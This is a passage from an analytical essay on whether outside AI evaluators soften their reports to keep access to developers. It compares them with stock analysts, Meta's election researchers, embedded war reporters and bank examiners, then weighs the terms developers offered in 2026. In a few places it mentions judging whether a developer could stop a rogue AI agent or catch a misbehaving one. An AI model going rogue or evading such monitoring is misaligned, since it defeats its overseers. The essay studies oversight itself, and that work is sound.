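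The transcripts don't record who wanted to ask a question, so critical analysts may have kept quiet. To test this, Cohen and colleagues separated out the calls that ended with a statement that nobody was left in the queue, which were between a quarter and 30% of the total. A friendly set of questioners predicted bad news about the company only on the other calls, which suggests that managers had been avoiding difficult questions. The paper also cites Colin Gillis, an analyst sceptical of Amazon, who told *The Seattle Times* in 2013 that the company had frozen him out of its calls.

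### What analysts say about the pressure

In early 2013, Brown, Call and colleagues surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 of them for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2013). More than half had direct contact at least five times a year with the chief executive or finance chief of the companies they followed. The analysts rated private phone calls as the most useful form of contact, ahead of public earnings calls, and described good relationships with managers as important to their careers.

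The same analysts didn't expect to suffer much for being negative. When Brown and colleagues asked what would probably follow a forecast or recommendation well below everyone else's, the analysts most often expected more credibility with their clients, the investors who use their research. They thought lower pay or a missed promotion unlikely.

This is the best evidence against a strong effect of access, and it fits poorly with Ke and Yu's finding about job losses. The two studies cover different periods, and analysts may be reluctant to admit to a researcher that they bend their views. Only 10.9% of the 3,341 analysts invited completed the survey, and those who felt most compromised may not have answered. But analysts do have a commercial reason to be honest, since they ranked client satisfaction as the second most important influence on their pay, after knowledge of their industry.

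### Regulation FD as a natural experiment

On October 23, 2000, the United States banned companies from giving important information only to selected analysts or investors. Under Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), a company that intentionally reveals such information must reveal it to everyone at once. If it does so by accident, it has 24 hours to tell the rest of the market.

The rule was imposed from outside, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare the same relationship before and after it took effect. Friendly analysts' advantage in accuracy should have shrunk if it came from managers telling them more, and lasted if it came from understanding the companies better.

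Chen and Matsumoto found the advantage before the rule but not after it. Similarly, Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD*, found that working for a large brokerage and having long experience of a particular company were no longer associated with better forecasts once the rule took effect. Both results suggest that private information from managers had mattered, and they count against the innocent explanation.

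These findings are weaker than they look, though. Chen and Matsumoto could have missed a smaller advantage that persisted, because only about 20 of the 106 months in their sample came after the rule. The rule also applied to all companies on the same day, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and it came shortly after the internet boom collapsed. In 2003, regulators reached a settlement with the ten largest securities firms over biased research. Chen and Palmon found that analysts' recommendations responded more evenly to good and bad news after the two reforms, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

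The rule also had a drawback. Agrawal, Chadha and Chen (2006), in *The Behavior and Performance of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that forecasts became less accurate afterwards, especially early forecasts and those for smaller companies, and that analysts disagreed more. Some companies may have responded to the ban by telling analysts less, so that the favoured analysts lost information without the others gaining it.

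Favouritism also continued after the rule, when all the calls Mayew studied took place. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) studied conferences where brokers bring investors and managers together, and found that brokers who hosted them made more accurate forecasts than those who didn't. Managers could also still privately discuss details too minor for the rule to cover, and an analyst could combine several of these into something valuable.

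### Forecasts that investors could check

Before Regulation FD changed what managers could tell analysts, another reform made it easier for investors to check what analysts told them. Between 1993 and 1996, American companies began filing their reports through EDGAR, an electronic database that soon became free to read online. The Securities and Exchange Commission added companies in ten waves, assigning them at random apart from taking their size into account. Researchers could therefore compare companies already in the database with similar ones not yet in it.

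Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, found that analysts' forecasts for a company became less optimistic and more accurate after it joined. The change was larger among analysts with stronger reasons to skew their forecasts, such as ties to the company's management. But analysts' recommendations became more favourable. Investors can check a forecast against the company's reported earnings, whereas a "buy" recommendation is an opinion and much harder to prove wrong. Chang and colleagues think it plausible, but don't claim to have proved, that analysts began to favour companies through their recommendations instead of their forecasts.

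### The measured effect of fees

The best-known study of banking fees is Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to manage the sale. The study covered 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and compared "buy" recommendations from the underwriters' own analysts with those from analysts at other firms. Over the following year, the shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did about 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts.

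The result is striking because the underwriters should have known these companies better than anyone. But a company may choose a bank because its analysts already admire the company, so some of the optimism may predate the fee. Later findings differ on the size of the problem. Ke and Yu list several studies that found banking business biased analysts' work and two that found no such evidence.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found a much larger distortion in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. When the researchers had independent teams repeat the measurements, 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, compared with the 7% the auditors had reported.

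### How far the effects can be compared

| Study | What the assessor could lose | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Matsumoto | Private information from managers | Change in relative forecast accuracy | Larger gain for favourable analysts before Regulation FD, no detectable difference after |
| Ke and Yu | Private information from managers | Accuracy rank from 0 to 100 | About 6.5 points higher for analysts who used the pattern managers prefer |
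| Cohen and colleagues | The chance to question managers in public | Probability of asking a question | About 6 percentage points higher for each step up in the recommendation |
| Michaely and Womack | Banking fees paid to the analyst's employer | Share returns in the year after a "buy" | About 18 percentage points lower for underwriters' analysts |
| Duflo and co-authors | Payment from the audited plant | Plants over the particulate limit | 7% according to auditors, 59% in fact |

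The results can't be compared directly, because a place in an accuracy ranking can't be converted into a share return or a false pollution reading. The studies also measure different stages of the problem. The access studies mostly measure what friendly analysts gained, and so what an honest critic stood to lose, while the two fee studies measure how far the published verdicts were from the truth. How heavily managers punished critics doesn't show how many analysts gave in.

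One comparison does use the same scale. In Cohen and colleagues' American sample, analysts who got to ask questions had rated the company 0.15 steps higher on average than those who didn't. According to the paper, this gap is about as large as the extra optimism of analysts whose employers underwrite the company's shares. But this doesn't show that the biases are equal, because managers could produce the whole 0.15 by choosing analysts who sincerely admired the company, without anyone changing a recommendation.

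Ke and Yu offer a more useful test, comparing analysts at investment banks with analysts at pure brokerages, which earn no banking fees. They found no sign that analysts benefited more from forecasts that pleased managers if they worked at banks, so banking fees can't be the whole explanation. However, the brokerages still had commercial interests, since they earn commissions when investors trade, and finding no difference doesn't show that the effects were equal. Of these studies, this one is still the closest to the case of an evaluator that refuses a developer's money but needs its permission, and it suggests that refusing the money would not remove the pressure.

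### What applies to AI evaluators

Like company managers, AI developers can quietly give a critic less information. Ke and Yu's finding about insider share sales suggests that the pressure on evaluators might be greatest when a developer is about to sell shares to the public, because it then has more to lose from an alarming report than usual.

Prestige may protect the best-known evaluators, as it protected prestigious analysts who downgraded companies in Mayew's study. This would help explain why METR has kept its access after several critical reports. But well-known analysts were also more likely to issue forecasts that managers preferred. Ke and Yu suggest that managers saved their favours for analysts whom investors listened to. A famous evaluator may find it safer to criticise a developer but also receive more tempting offers of access.

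The friendly analysts' last forecasts were more accurate than their rivals'. The friendly analysts had apparently traded some independence for information, and investors who used their forecasts may have been better off. An AI evaluator could make the same trade. The public may learn more from a slightly softened report by someone who spent three weeks inside a company than from a blunt one by someone who could only test the finished product. The danger is that readers can't tell how much a report has been softened.

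Analysts usually cover more companies than AI evaluators do. The average analyst in Ke and Yu's annual sample followed about 14, so a quarrel with one company's manager put access to roughly 7% of them at risk. METR has assessed individual models in partnership with only two developers. An analyst who loses access to a company can also still forecast its earnings from public accounts, but an evaluator has no such substitute for an unreleased model. Both differences suggest that access could influence AI evaluators more than it influenced analysts.

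Analysts also face a check that AI evaluators lack. Investors can compare their forecasts with actual earnings within months, and the share price can reveal a misleading impression almost as fast. In April 2007, the packaging company Sealed Air took questions on its earnings call only from analysts who rated it highly, and they asked nothing difficult. Three months later it missed expectations, and its shares fell 7%. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a developer could stop a rogue AI agent, the error might stay hidden for years, because a lack of incidents could just mean that no agent had seriously tried to go rogue.

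Once a model is public, other testers can check a measurement of its hacking ability by repeating it, but they can't easily check a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate. If evaluators behave as analysts did after EDGAR, they will report test scores accurately and soften mainly their judgements.

The effect of nonprofit motives is harder to judge. METR's staff don't earn bonuses for bringing in banking business, but concern for the public can give them a reason to protect access, as in the earlier illustration. A nonprofit also lacks the analysts' main protection, a large group of customers who pay for accurate work and notice when they don't get it. Donors could provide similar protection by rewarding unwelcome findings, but most would struggle to tell a softened report from an accurate one with reassuring findings.

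### Three feasible tests

Researchers could test AI evaluators directly. The easiest first step would be to compare an evaluator's reports on tests that a developer invited with its reports on uninvited tests. METR has both kinds, but only three of its assessments had no company involvement. Even if half of all its reports were soft, invited or not, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three uninvited reports looked blunt, so comparing the existing reports could easily mislead.

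An evaluator could get a better sample by buying ordinary access to released models and testing them, without asking the developer, on the same tasks it used in its invited work. Readers who didn't know which reports had been invited could then compare each summary with the raw results and judge whether it was milder than the results justified. They would need the raw results because a developer's explanations sometimes make a milder summary correct.

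A second test would compare full reports with their public versions, using the private reports behind METR's Frontier Risk Report and the review of OpenAI's monitoring. Two groups of readers bound by confidentiality could each read one version, without knowing that another existed, and estimate how likely the company is to catch a misbehaving agent. If readers of the public version consistently gave higher estimates, that would show that the cuts made the company look better.

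A security specialist could then mark which cuts protected a trade secret or an unfixed vulnerability. The remaining cuts would need another explanation. This test would miss anything the evaluator left out of both versions, and an evaluator that fears losing access may also soften the private report, because the developer reads it.

The third test would follow the example of Regulation FD and compare reports from before and after an evaluator's access becomes guaranteed. If every developer gave the guarantee on the same day, researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison, as was the case in 2000. It would be better for developers to start at different times, in random order, as companies joined EDGAR. With four developers there are 24 possible orders, so even the clearest possible result would have about a 4% probability of arising by chance. That is barely convincing, but a fifth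 developer would cut the probability to less than 1%.

Researchers would need to track several aspects of each report, because evaluators might become blunter in one and softer in another. They could record how many redactions the evaluator contested, whether it compared companies by name, and how long it waited to publish. Evaluators would have to start keeping these records before any guarantee took effect, since nobody could reliably reconstruct them later.

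## What happened to researchers, reporters and bank examiners who worked inside by permission?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, whereas stock analysts mostly study companies from outside. The evaluators may come to like the people they assess and depend on them for nearly everything they learn. Academics, war reporters and bank examiners have all worked this way, and someone has looked at how it affected each group.

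### The academics who studied Facebook

In early 2020, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Working with Meta's researchers, they ran experiments that no outsider could have run alone. For example, they paid some users to leave the platforms for a while and showed others the newest posts first instead of the posts an algorithm had chosen.

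Both sides expected people to distrust the results, so they agreed on safeguards. Facebook (2020) promised that it would not pay the academics and that the research would be pre-registered, which means publishing the planned analyses before seeing any data. The academics controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication.

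The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In a 2023 *Science* commentary, he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future work, because the academics had "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his statement in the commentary that independence by permission "is not independent at all".

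### Where Meta had influence

Meta could veto anything that might endanger users' privacy or break a legal obligation. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta also allowed only experiments that required no new engineering, although some academics had wanted to test new features that might reduce polarization. The studies could therefore show what happened when users lost the existing algorithm, but not whether Meta could have built a better one.

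The election researchers' refusal of money unexpectedly made them more dependent on Meta's employees. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. The election researchers turned this down to avoid any financial tie, so they never had the raw data on their own computers. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

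Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. Meta refused one team's request for data on which users were connected to each other. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. When an academic objected, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He did see Meta's staff freely offer advice on research methods.

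Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There were also ordinary reasons to start with the experiments, which were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. A broader paper on how information spreads through Facebook had to wait until after those headlines had appeared. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) issued another working paper from the project in May 2025, four and a half years after the election.

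The academics had no control over Meta's publicity. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought he had overstated the findings. Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause. One of the papers also had a result much less favorable to Meta. Stroud said in Reimagining the Internet's *Does Facebook change your politics?* that conservatives and liberals on Facebook saw largely separate political news, with segregation scores between 0.3 and 0.55, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary web browsing.

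The academics did win one argument about publicity. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. They probably had some leverage because Meta needed people to believe they were independent.

A later dispute concerns the emergency "break glass" measures that Meta used during the election period, which were temporary algorithm changes meant to reduce polarization. According to *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of an exchange with researchers from the project, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned these changes. If the usual feed was temporarily less polarizing, taking it away would have had less effect than at other times. The safeguards could not have caught this, because pre-registration commits researchers to a plan but doesn't stop the host from changing what they are studying.

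### The researchers' defence

Stroud argues that only a platform can run such experiments, and that researchers need experiments to establish cause and effect. She describes Meta's conditions as unsurprising. The studies had to be legal and feasible, protect privacy and concern the 2020 election, and the academics had "quite a bit of latitude" within those limits. She concedes that such research depends on companies allowing it, which they seldom do.

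Wagner agrees with much of this. The academics could not have done the work without Meta, and some of them were longtime critics of the company. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* summarises his finding that Meta mostly kept its promises. He did not report that any academic had changed a conclusion to please the company. Meta influenced which questions the team could ask, what data it had, and which results came out first. AI evaluators could face the same limits even if they control the wording of their reports.

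### The researchers Facebook cut off

Facebook treated another group of academics very differently. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of NYU ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on the platform. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that recorded the ads they saw. The extension did this without Facebook's permission, but the researchers also relied on Facebook accounts and data tools.

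Shortly before the 2020 election, Facebook sent the NYU researchers a letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their results. Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reported that on August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and the project's apps and pages, and cut off their access to its data tools.

Facebook's stated reason was privacy. Writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) said the researchers had collected data by unauthorised means. He added that Facebook had spent months trying to give them the access they had asked for in a way that protected privacy. He also said it was acting in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Facebook had accepted the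 order as part of a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that misused Facebook users' data.

Others found this explanation unconvincing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong" (Vincent, 2021, *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’*). Tech Policy Press argued that the tool took data without consent only from advertisers, whose ads were already public. Edelson claimed that Facebook acted hours after learning that her team was studying disinformation about the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol (Flux, 2021).

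The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Facebook had objected to the extension for most of a year, which supports its claim that the dispute wasn't new. But concern about how the extension collected data doesn't easily explain Facebook's demand that the researchers remove their results, unless those results exposed private information.

The ban also came during the election project, so the academics working with Meta could see what had happened to colleagues who worked without its permission. There is no evidence that this made them more cautious. But the ban does show that outsiders can depend on a company even when they have no agreement with it. AI researchers made this point in 2024 when they asked developers to promise not to ban them for good-faith testing.

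Researchers have since found ways to run some experiments without a platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses a study that reordered hostile partisan posts in people's feeds and found that this changed how they felt about the other party. The study tried the kind of intervention that Meta had not allowed the academics to design in the 2020 experiments. Its result doesn't contradict theirs, because it tested a different change.

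### Reporters who lived with soldiers

During the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, more than 600 journalists lived and travelled with military units, a practice the Pentagon called embedding. Under the rules, reporters could not change assignments after joining a unit. Officials said they wanted objective accounts from professional observers to counter Iraqi lies, and wanted Americans to see how well trained their troops were. Many reporters welcomed the programme because the military had kept them away from the fighting in Grenada, Panama and Afghanistan. Critics feared that they would write what *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, published in Contexts, calls "rosy stories about soldiers' courage and homesickness".

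In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), Pfau, Haigh and colleagues tested whether embedding changed the coverage. They collected 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War of 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military, how trustworthy it made the soldiers appear, and how "episodic" it was, meaning how much it focused on particular people and events rather than the wider context.

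| Measure | Embedded reporters | Other identified reporters | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military (seven-point scale) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 1.0 |
| Trustworthiness of soldiers (five-point scale) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 1.0 |
| Episodic framing (five-point scale) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 1.4 |

These differences are large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of one standard deviation means the average embedded article was more favourable than about 84% of the others. Later research found similar differences in television reports and in newspaper coverage from the occupation.

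But the average tone of the embedded reporters' articles was only slightly above the middle of the scale, and the average for the other articles was somewhat below it. Pfau and colleagues had no independent measure of how well the military was behaving, so they couldn't say which group's coverage was more accurate.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Military public affairs staff coded the articles, although any general sympathy they had for the military should have affected both groups. The article counts suggest that the comparison pooled all three wars, so some of the gap might reflect differences between the wars. Newspapers may have sent reporters who already admired the military, and an article about a platoon under fire will probably be warmer than one about strategy, whoever writes it.

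The average tone of newspaper coverage was 3.70 for the 2003 invasion, which was not significantly different from 3.90 for the Gulf War or 3.50 for Afghanistan. Pfau and colleagues had predicted more positive coverage in 2003 because so many reporters were embedded. Perhaps articles by other reporters balanced the embedded ones. Newspapers could print both kinds, which gave readers some protection. If only one evaluator has seen a developer's internal monitoring, the public has no second account of it.

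### Closeness without the threat of exclusion

Pfau and colleagues attribute the favourable tone to the reporters' closeness to the soldiers. People who share danger quickly come to trust each other, and the reporters depended on the soldiers for their safety. Some television reporters began to say "we" when describing the advance on Baghdad. One correspondent admitted being emotionally invested and wanting the unit to succeed. British reporters had felt a similar closeness in the Falklands War of 1982. They relied on the military for food, shelter and the transmission of their reports, and one said that friendliness with the soldiers could lead to self-censorship.

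Reporters may also have feared that the military would exclude them from future operations, but the study didn't test this. Fear would probably make reporters most careful about how they covered the officers who control access, whereas closeness to a unit would probably also make them write kindly about its privates, who can't exclude anyone. The embedded articles were more favourable to both the military in general and individual soldiers, by about the same amount. Closeness therefore probably played a part, but fear may have too.

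A better test would compare what reporters wrote while they were with a unit to what they wrote after they left journalism or changed subjects. Fear of exclusion should disappear once they no longer need access, but affection for the soldiers might last. The same test could work for evaluators who change careers, if their confidentiality agreements let them write about the developer.

Evaluators are unlikely to bond with a developer's staff as quickly or as strongly as embedded reporters bond with soldiers, because they don't come under fire together. But evaluators and developers' staff often come from the same profession and may already be friends. METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and these ties would remain even if every developer guaranteed METR permanent access.

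Embedded reporters described their own units vividly but saw little of the wider war, and a reader could mistake their reports for a complete picture. An evaluator who spends three weeks testing one monitoring system may similarly learn a lot about that system but little about whether managers act on its alerts.

### Examiners with offices inside banks

Bank examiners come closest to guaranteed access. They work for government regulators and have a legal right to inspect banks, which can't expel them for an unwelcome finding. Anthropic has cited them as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises many of the largest American banks, had offices inside several of them.

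After the financial crisis of 2008, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) told the US Senate that Dudley had called him in the late spring of 2009. That September, Beim and a small team produced a 27-page report, which later became public.

The report found that examiners were too deferential. A number of people told the team that supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully, according to Common Dreams (2014). Bloomberg reported that examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. METR similarly says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, although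 those companies can refuse to invite it back.

Examiners still needed information from the banks. A bank must answer a regulator's questions, but its employees can take their time and interpret each question narrowly. An examiner on good terms with them may hear about a problem before knowing to ask about it. That gives the examiner a reason to stay friendly even when nobody can withdraw permission.

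Much of the pressure also came from the New York Fed itself. Managers made decisions by consensus, and layers of review watered down the findings. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior, and those who spoke out were "frequently hammered down", according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. Even a bank that couldn't remove an examiner could exploit this by complaining to the examiner's boss. CU Times (2014) quotes the report on how important it was for examiners to have senior managers' support when a bank complained that they were too intrusive.

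Officials at the New York Fed reportedly asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", which describes regulators who come to serve the industry they oversee. The source is ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA, a trade body for small banks, had its own reasons to complain about lenient treatment of large ones.

### The Segarra recordings and the Fed's answer

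In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published a story based on secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner. It described a culture of deference to large banks, especially Goldman Sachs, and said the few examiners who objected were sidelined. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, linked the recordings to the problems Beim had found five years earlier.

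A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that November. The record includes a 2011 statement to the same subcommittee by a Fed official, who said that the Fed raised significant concerns "forcefully" with senior managers and held them accountable. By 2014, former employees were giving a different account of the teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, describing struggles among examiners and expertise that nobody valued.

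This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Beim's team drew its conclusions just after a disaster, when any restraint would have looked like a failure. Segarra recorded conversations she was part of, and journalists chose which parts listeners heard. Neither source compared examiners inside the banks with similar examiners outside, so we can't tell how much of the deference came from working inside. But Beim's team interviewed the New York Fed's own staff, who had little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

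### Rotation and its limits

Regulators often rotate examiners between banks so that they don't become too attached to one, but some expertise is lost with each move. If an examiner needs six months to learn how a bank works, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one. AI companies change their systems so quickly that an evaluator's knowledge might go out of date anyway, in which case rotation would sacrifice less expertise. A small nonprofit would still have trouble finding enough qualified people to rotate.

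Rotation also wouldn't have fixed most of what Beim described. A newly arrived examiner faces the same managers, layers of review and need for information. The examiner may also still hope for a job at the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this risk at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator. According to Mondaq, it found that the regulator had not put in place a process for deciding when to review the work of departing examiners who had accepted jobs with banks it regulated. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since developers are obvious employers for people who know how to test their models.

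### What guaranteed access leaves in place

The earlier illustration counted only the risk of losing access and left out these other pressures. Let K be the cost of a blunt report that would remain even if access were guaranteed, such as strained friendships and information that employees stop volunteering. The evaluator now does better by softening if

Δp·V + K > B + d·R

With the original invented values, Δp·V is 10 and the right side is 9. Guaranteed access would reduce Δp·V to zero, so the evaluator would report bluntly as long as K was below 9. If K were 4, for example, the guarantee would reduce the left side from 14 to 4, which is below 9.

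The same guarantee would do less for an evaluator whose managers water down its findings before publication. Writing a blunt draft then achieves little, so B falls towards zero. The right side is then only 3, and a K of 4 is enough to make softening worthwhile. The New York Fed's examiners may have been in a similar position. They had little reason to fear expulsion, but also little reason to expect that confronting a bank would achieve anything.

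Evaluators could reduce K by having people with no ties to a developer review the findings of those who work inside it. These reviewers would have no friendships with staff to protect, but they would know only what the inside team tells them. Direct access to records would help, because an evaluator who can search a developer's internal test results doesn't have to rely on an employee to mention the important one. The election researchers relied on an employee in this way when they asked Meta about network data.

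## Which promises by developers would remove the leverage?

A developer can promise not to use access against an evaluator that criticises it, although no promise can remove the friendships between its staff and its evaluators. In September and October 2026, developers and evaluators published several sets of terms for outside assessments. Most of these terms cover who controls the report. Far fewer cover whether the developer will invite the evaluator back, even though evaluators' fear of not being invited back gives the developer most of its leverage.

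### The terms on offer

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a September 12 essay that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in the public letter on evaluator independence, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October. METR published its principles on October 14, and Anthropic announced three tiers of access the next day.

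NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the tiers and summarises METR's principles. A dash in the table means that press accounts of the terms don't mention the subject.

| Terms | Publication | Redactions | Access | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge (September) | Evaluators publish key findings without editorial control | – | Evaluators work inside Anthropic | An ongoing arrangement |
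| Public letter (September) | Evaluators control their findings | – | Broad access to developers | Protection from retaliation |
| OpenAI's principles (September) | Assessors control their findings | Developers may protect sensitive information | Both sides agree on scope and access before testing | – |
| METR's principles (October) | Timely publication | Openness about redactions | Private interviews with staff, openness about limits on access | – |
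| Anthropic's lowest tier (October) | Only with Anthropic's approval | – | Narrow investigations | – |
| Anthropic's middle tier (October) | No approval necessary | Evaluators can challenge them publicly | More information | – |
| Anthropic's top tier (October) | No approval necessary | Narrowly defined, and evaluators can challenge them publicly | Close to an employee's | – |

Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

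Anthropic may want to get to know an evaluator before trusting it with more. But the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which must approve the review and will then decide whether to move the reviewer up a tier. Anthropic could remove this incentive by publishing criteria for moving up that don't depend on what the reviewer finds.

Other companies have committed to less. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments, but this doesn't bind either company to any of the terms in the table. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in late September, made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures but did not specify how evaluators should work.

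### The dispute over editorial control

Developers offered evaluators less in private negotiations than in public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about their trade secrets, were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

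Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it said it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. Anthropic therefore confirmed that it wanted a veto over new evaluators' reports.

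An inexperienced evaluator might well misunderstand a model, which is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on a draft. It is a weaker reason to require Anthropic's approval, since Anthropic could publish a correction if the evaluator ignored its comments. The rule also gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators least able to resist it, because newcomers lack METR's reputation and press coverage.

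OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, though it does redact confidential information. How much control that gives it depends on what counts as confidential.

By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person familiar with the matter. Reuters published its account the following week, so embarrassment over the article can't explain the change, though reporters' questions might. On October 15, Anthropic announced publication rights for METR that were close to those in Amodei's essay. The essay's pledge apparently didn't stop Anthropic from asking for more control, but it may have made the request hard to defend.

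### Promises that protect future access

A developer could guarantee access for a fixed term, whatever the evaluator finds. This promise addresses the fear of losing access most directly, so it could reduce softening at every stage, from the choice of questions to the timing of the report. The developer could evade it by honouring the term but answering questions slowly or assigning fewer employees to help, or it could wait for the term to end. An evaluator with a two-year guarantee has little to fear in the first year, but it will write its last reports while the developer is deciding whether to renew.

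A long notice period would avoid this problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. If the developer had to give a year's notice before ending access, the evaluator could always count on four more reports. Suppose the evaluator expects twenty future reports worth 5 each. The notice period would then protect 20 of the 100 at stake. In the earlier illustration, this would reduce the evaluator's expected loss from a blunt report from 10 to 8, which is less than the 9 it would lose by softening. Once notice was given, the evaluator would also have a year with nothing more to lose from this developer, which might discourage the developer from giving notice.

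A promise of minimum testing time has a narrower purpose, which is to make it harder for an evaluator to blame a lack of time for skipping an awkward test. The proposed minimum is 20 business days for each of the access levels described earlier. But a developer could provide an early version of the model and change it on day 15, or allow so few requests that the extra days made little difference. The developer would also need to promise a minimum number of test runs and restart the testing period after any important change to the model.

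A developer could also promise to publish its reasons if it ends an evaluator's access, which would make a false excuse riskier. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that developers be required to give an evaluator a specific reason when they refuse a request for information. A public explanation would go further, though the developer could still make it vague. The promise would be more useful if the evaluator could publish a reply and the developer also had to state whether other evaluators kept the same access.

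Protection from retaliation, which the signatories of the September letter requested, is harder to define because a developer can retaliate without ending a contract. It could stop giving an evaluator free tokens, reject a member of the evaluator's team or warn its own employees to tell the evaluator less. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that the promise should also cover a developer's employees who talk to evaluators as part of their jobs. The developer would have to write down in advance what these employees may discuss, but the promise would not need to protect employees who leak secrets.

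Proving a motive would still be difficult. A developer could partly avoid this problem by agreeing not to reduce an evaluator's access for a year after a critical report unless a body outside its management approved. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious unresolved safety concerns to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same bodies could review decisions to end access. They belong to the companies, so the safeguard would be modest, but an executive angry about a report would have to persuade someone else before ending access.

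### Promises about the report

If a developer gives up its publication veto, the evaluator can keep an unfavourable sentence in the summary without risking the whole report. The developer might still get much the same result through a confidentiality clause. Almost all of an embedded evaluator's evidence is non-public, so a contract that requires the developer's consent to publish non-public information can work as a veto.

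A developer could also take months to review a draft. METR's request for timely publication addresses this, but the promise needs a specific deadline. Under a 30-day limit, for example, the evaluator could publish on day 31 and mark any remaining disputes in the text. The contract could allow a longer delay for an unfixed security weakness, as long as the evaluator could announce the delay.

If developers promised to redact only listed categories, the evaluator would not have to negotiate over every awkward detail. CNA reports that Anthropic's limits for METR cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The list is short, but the words "such as" matter because an open-ended list protects the evaluator much less.

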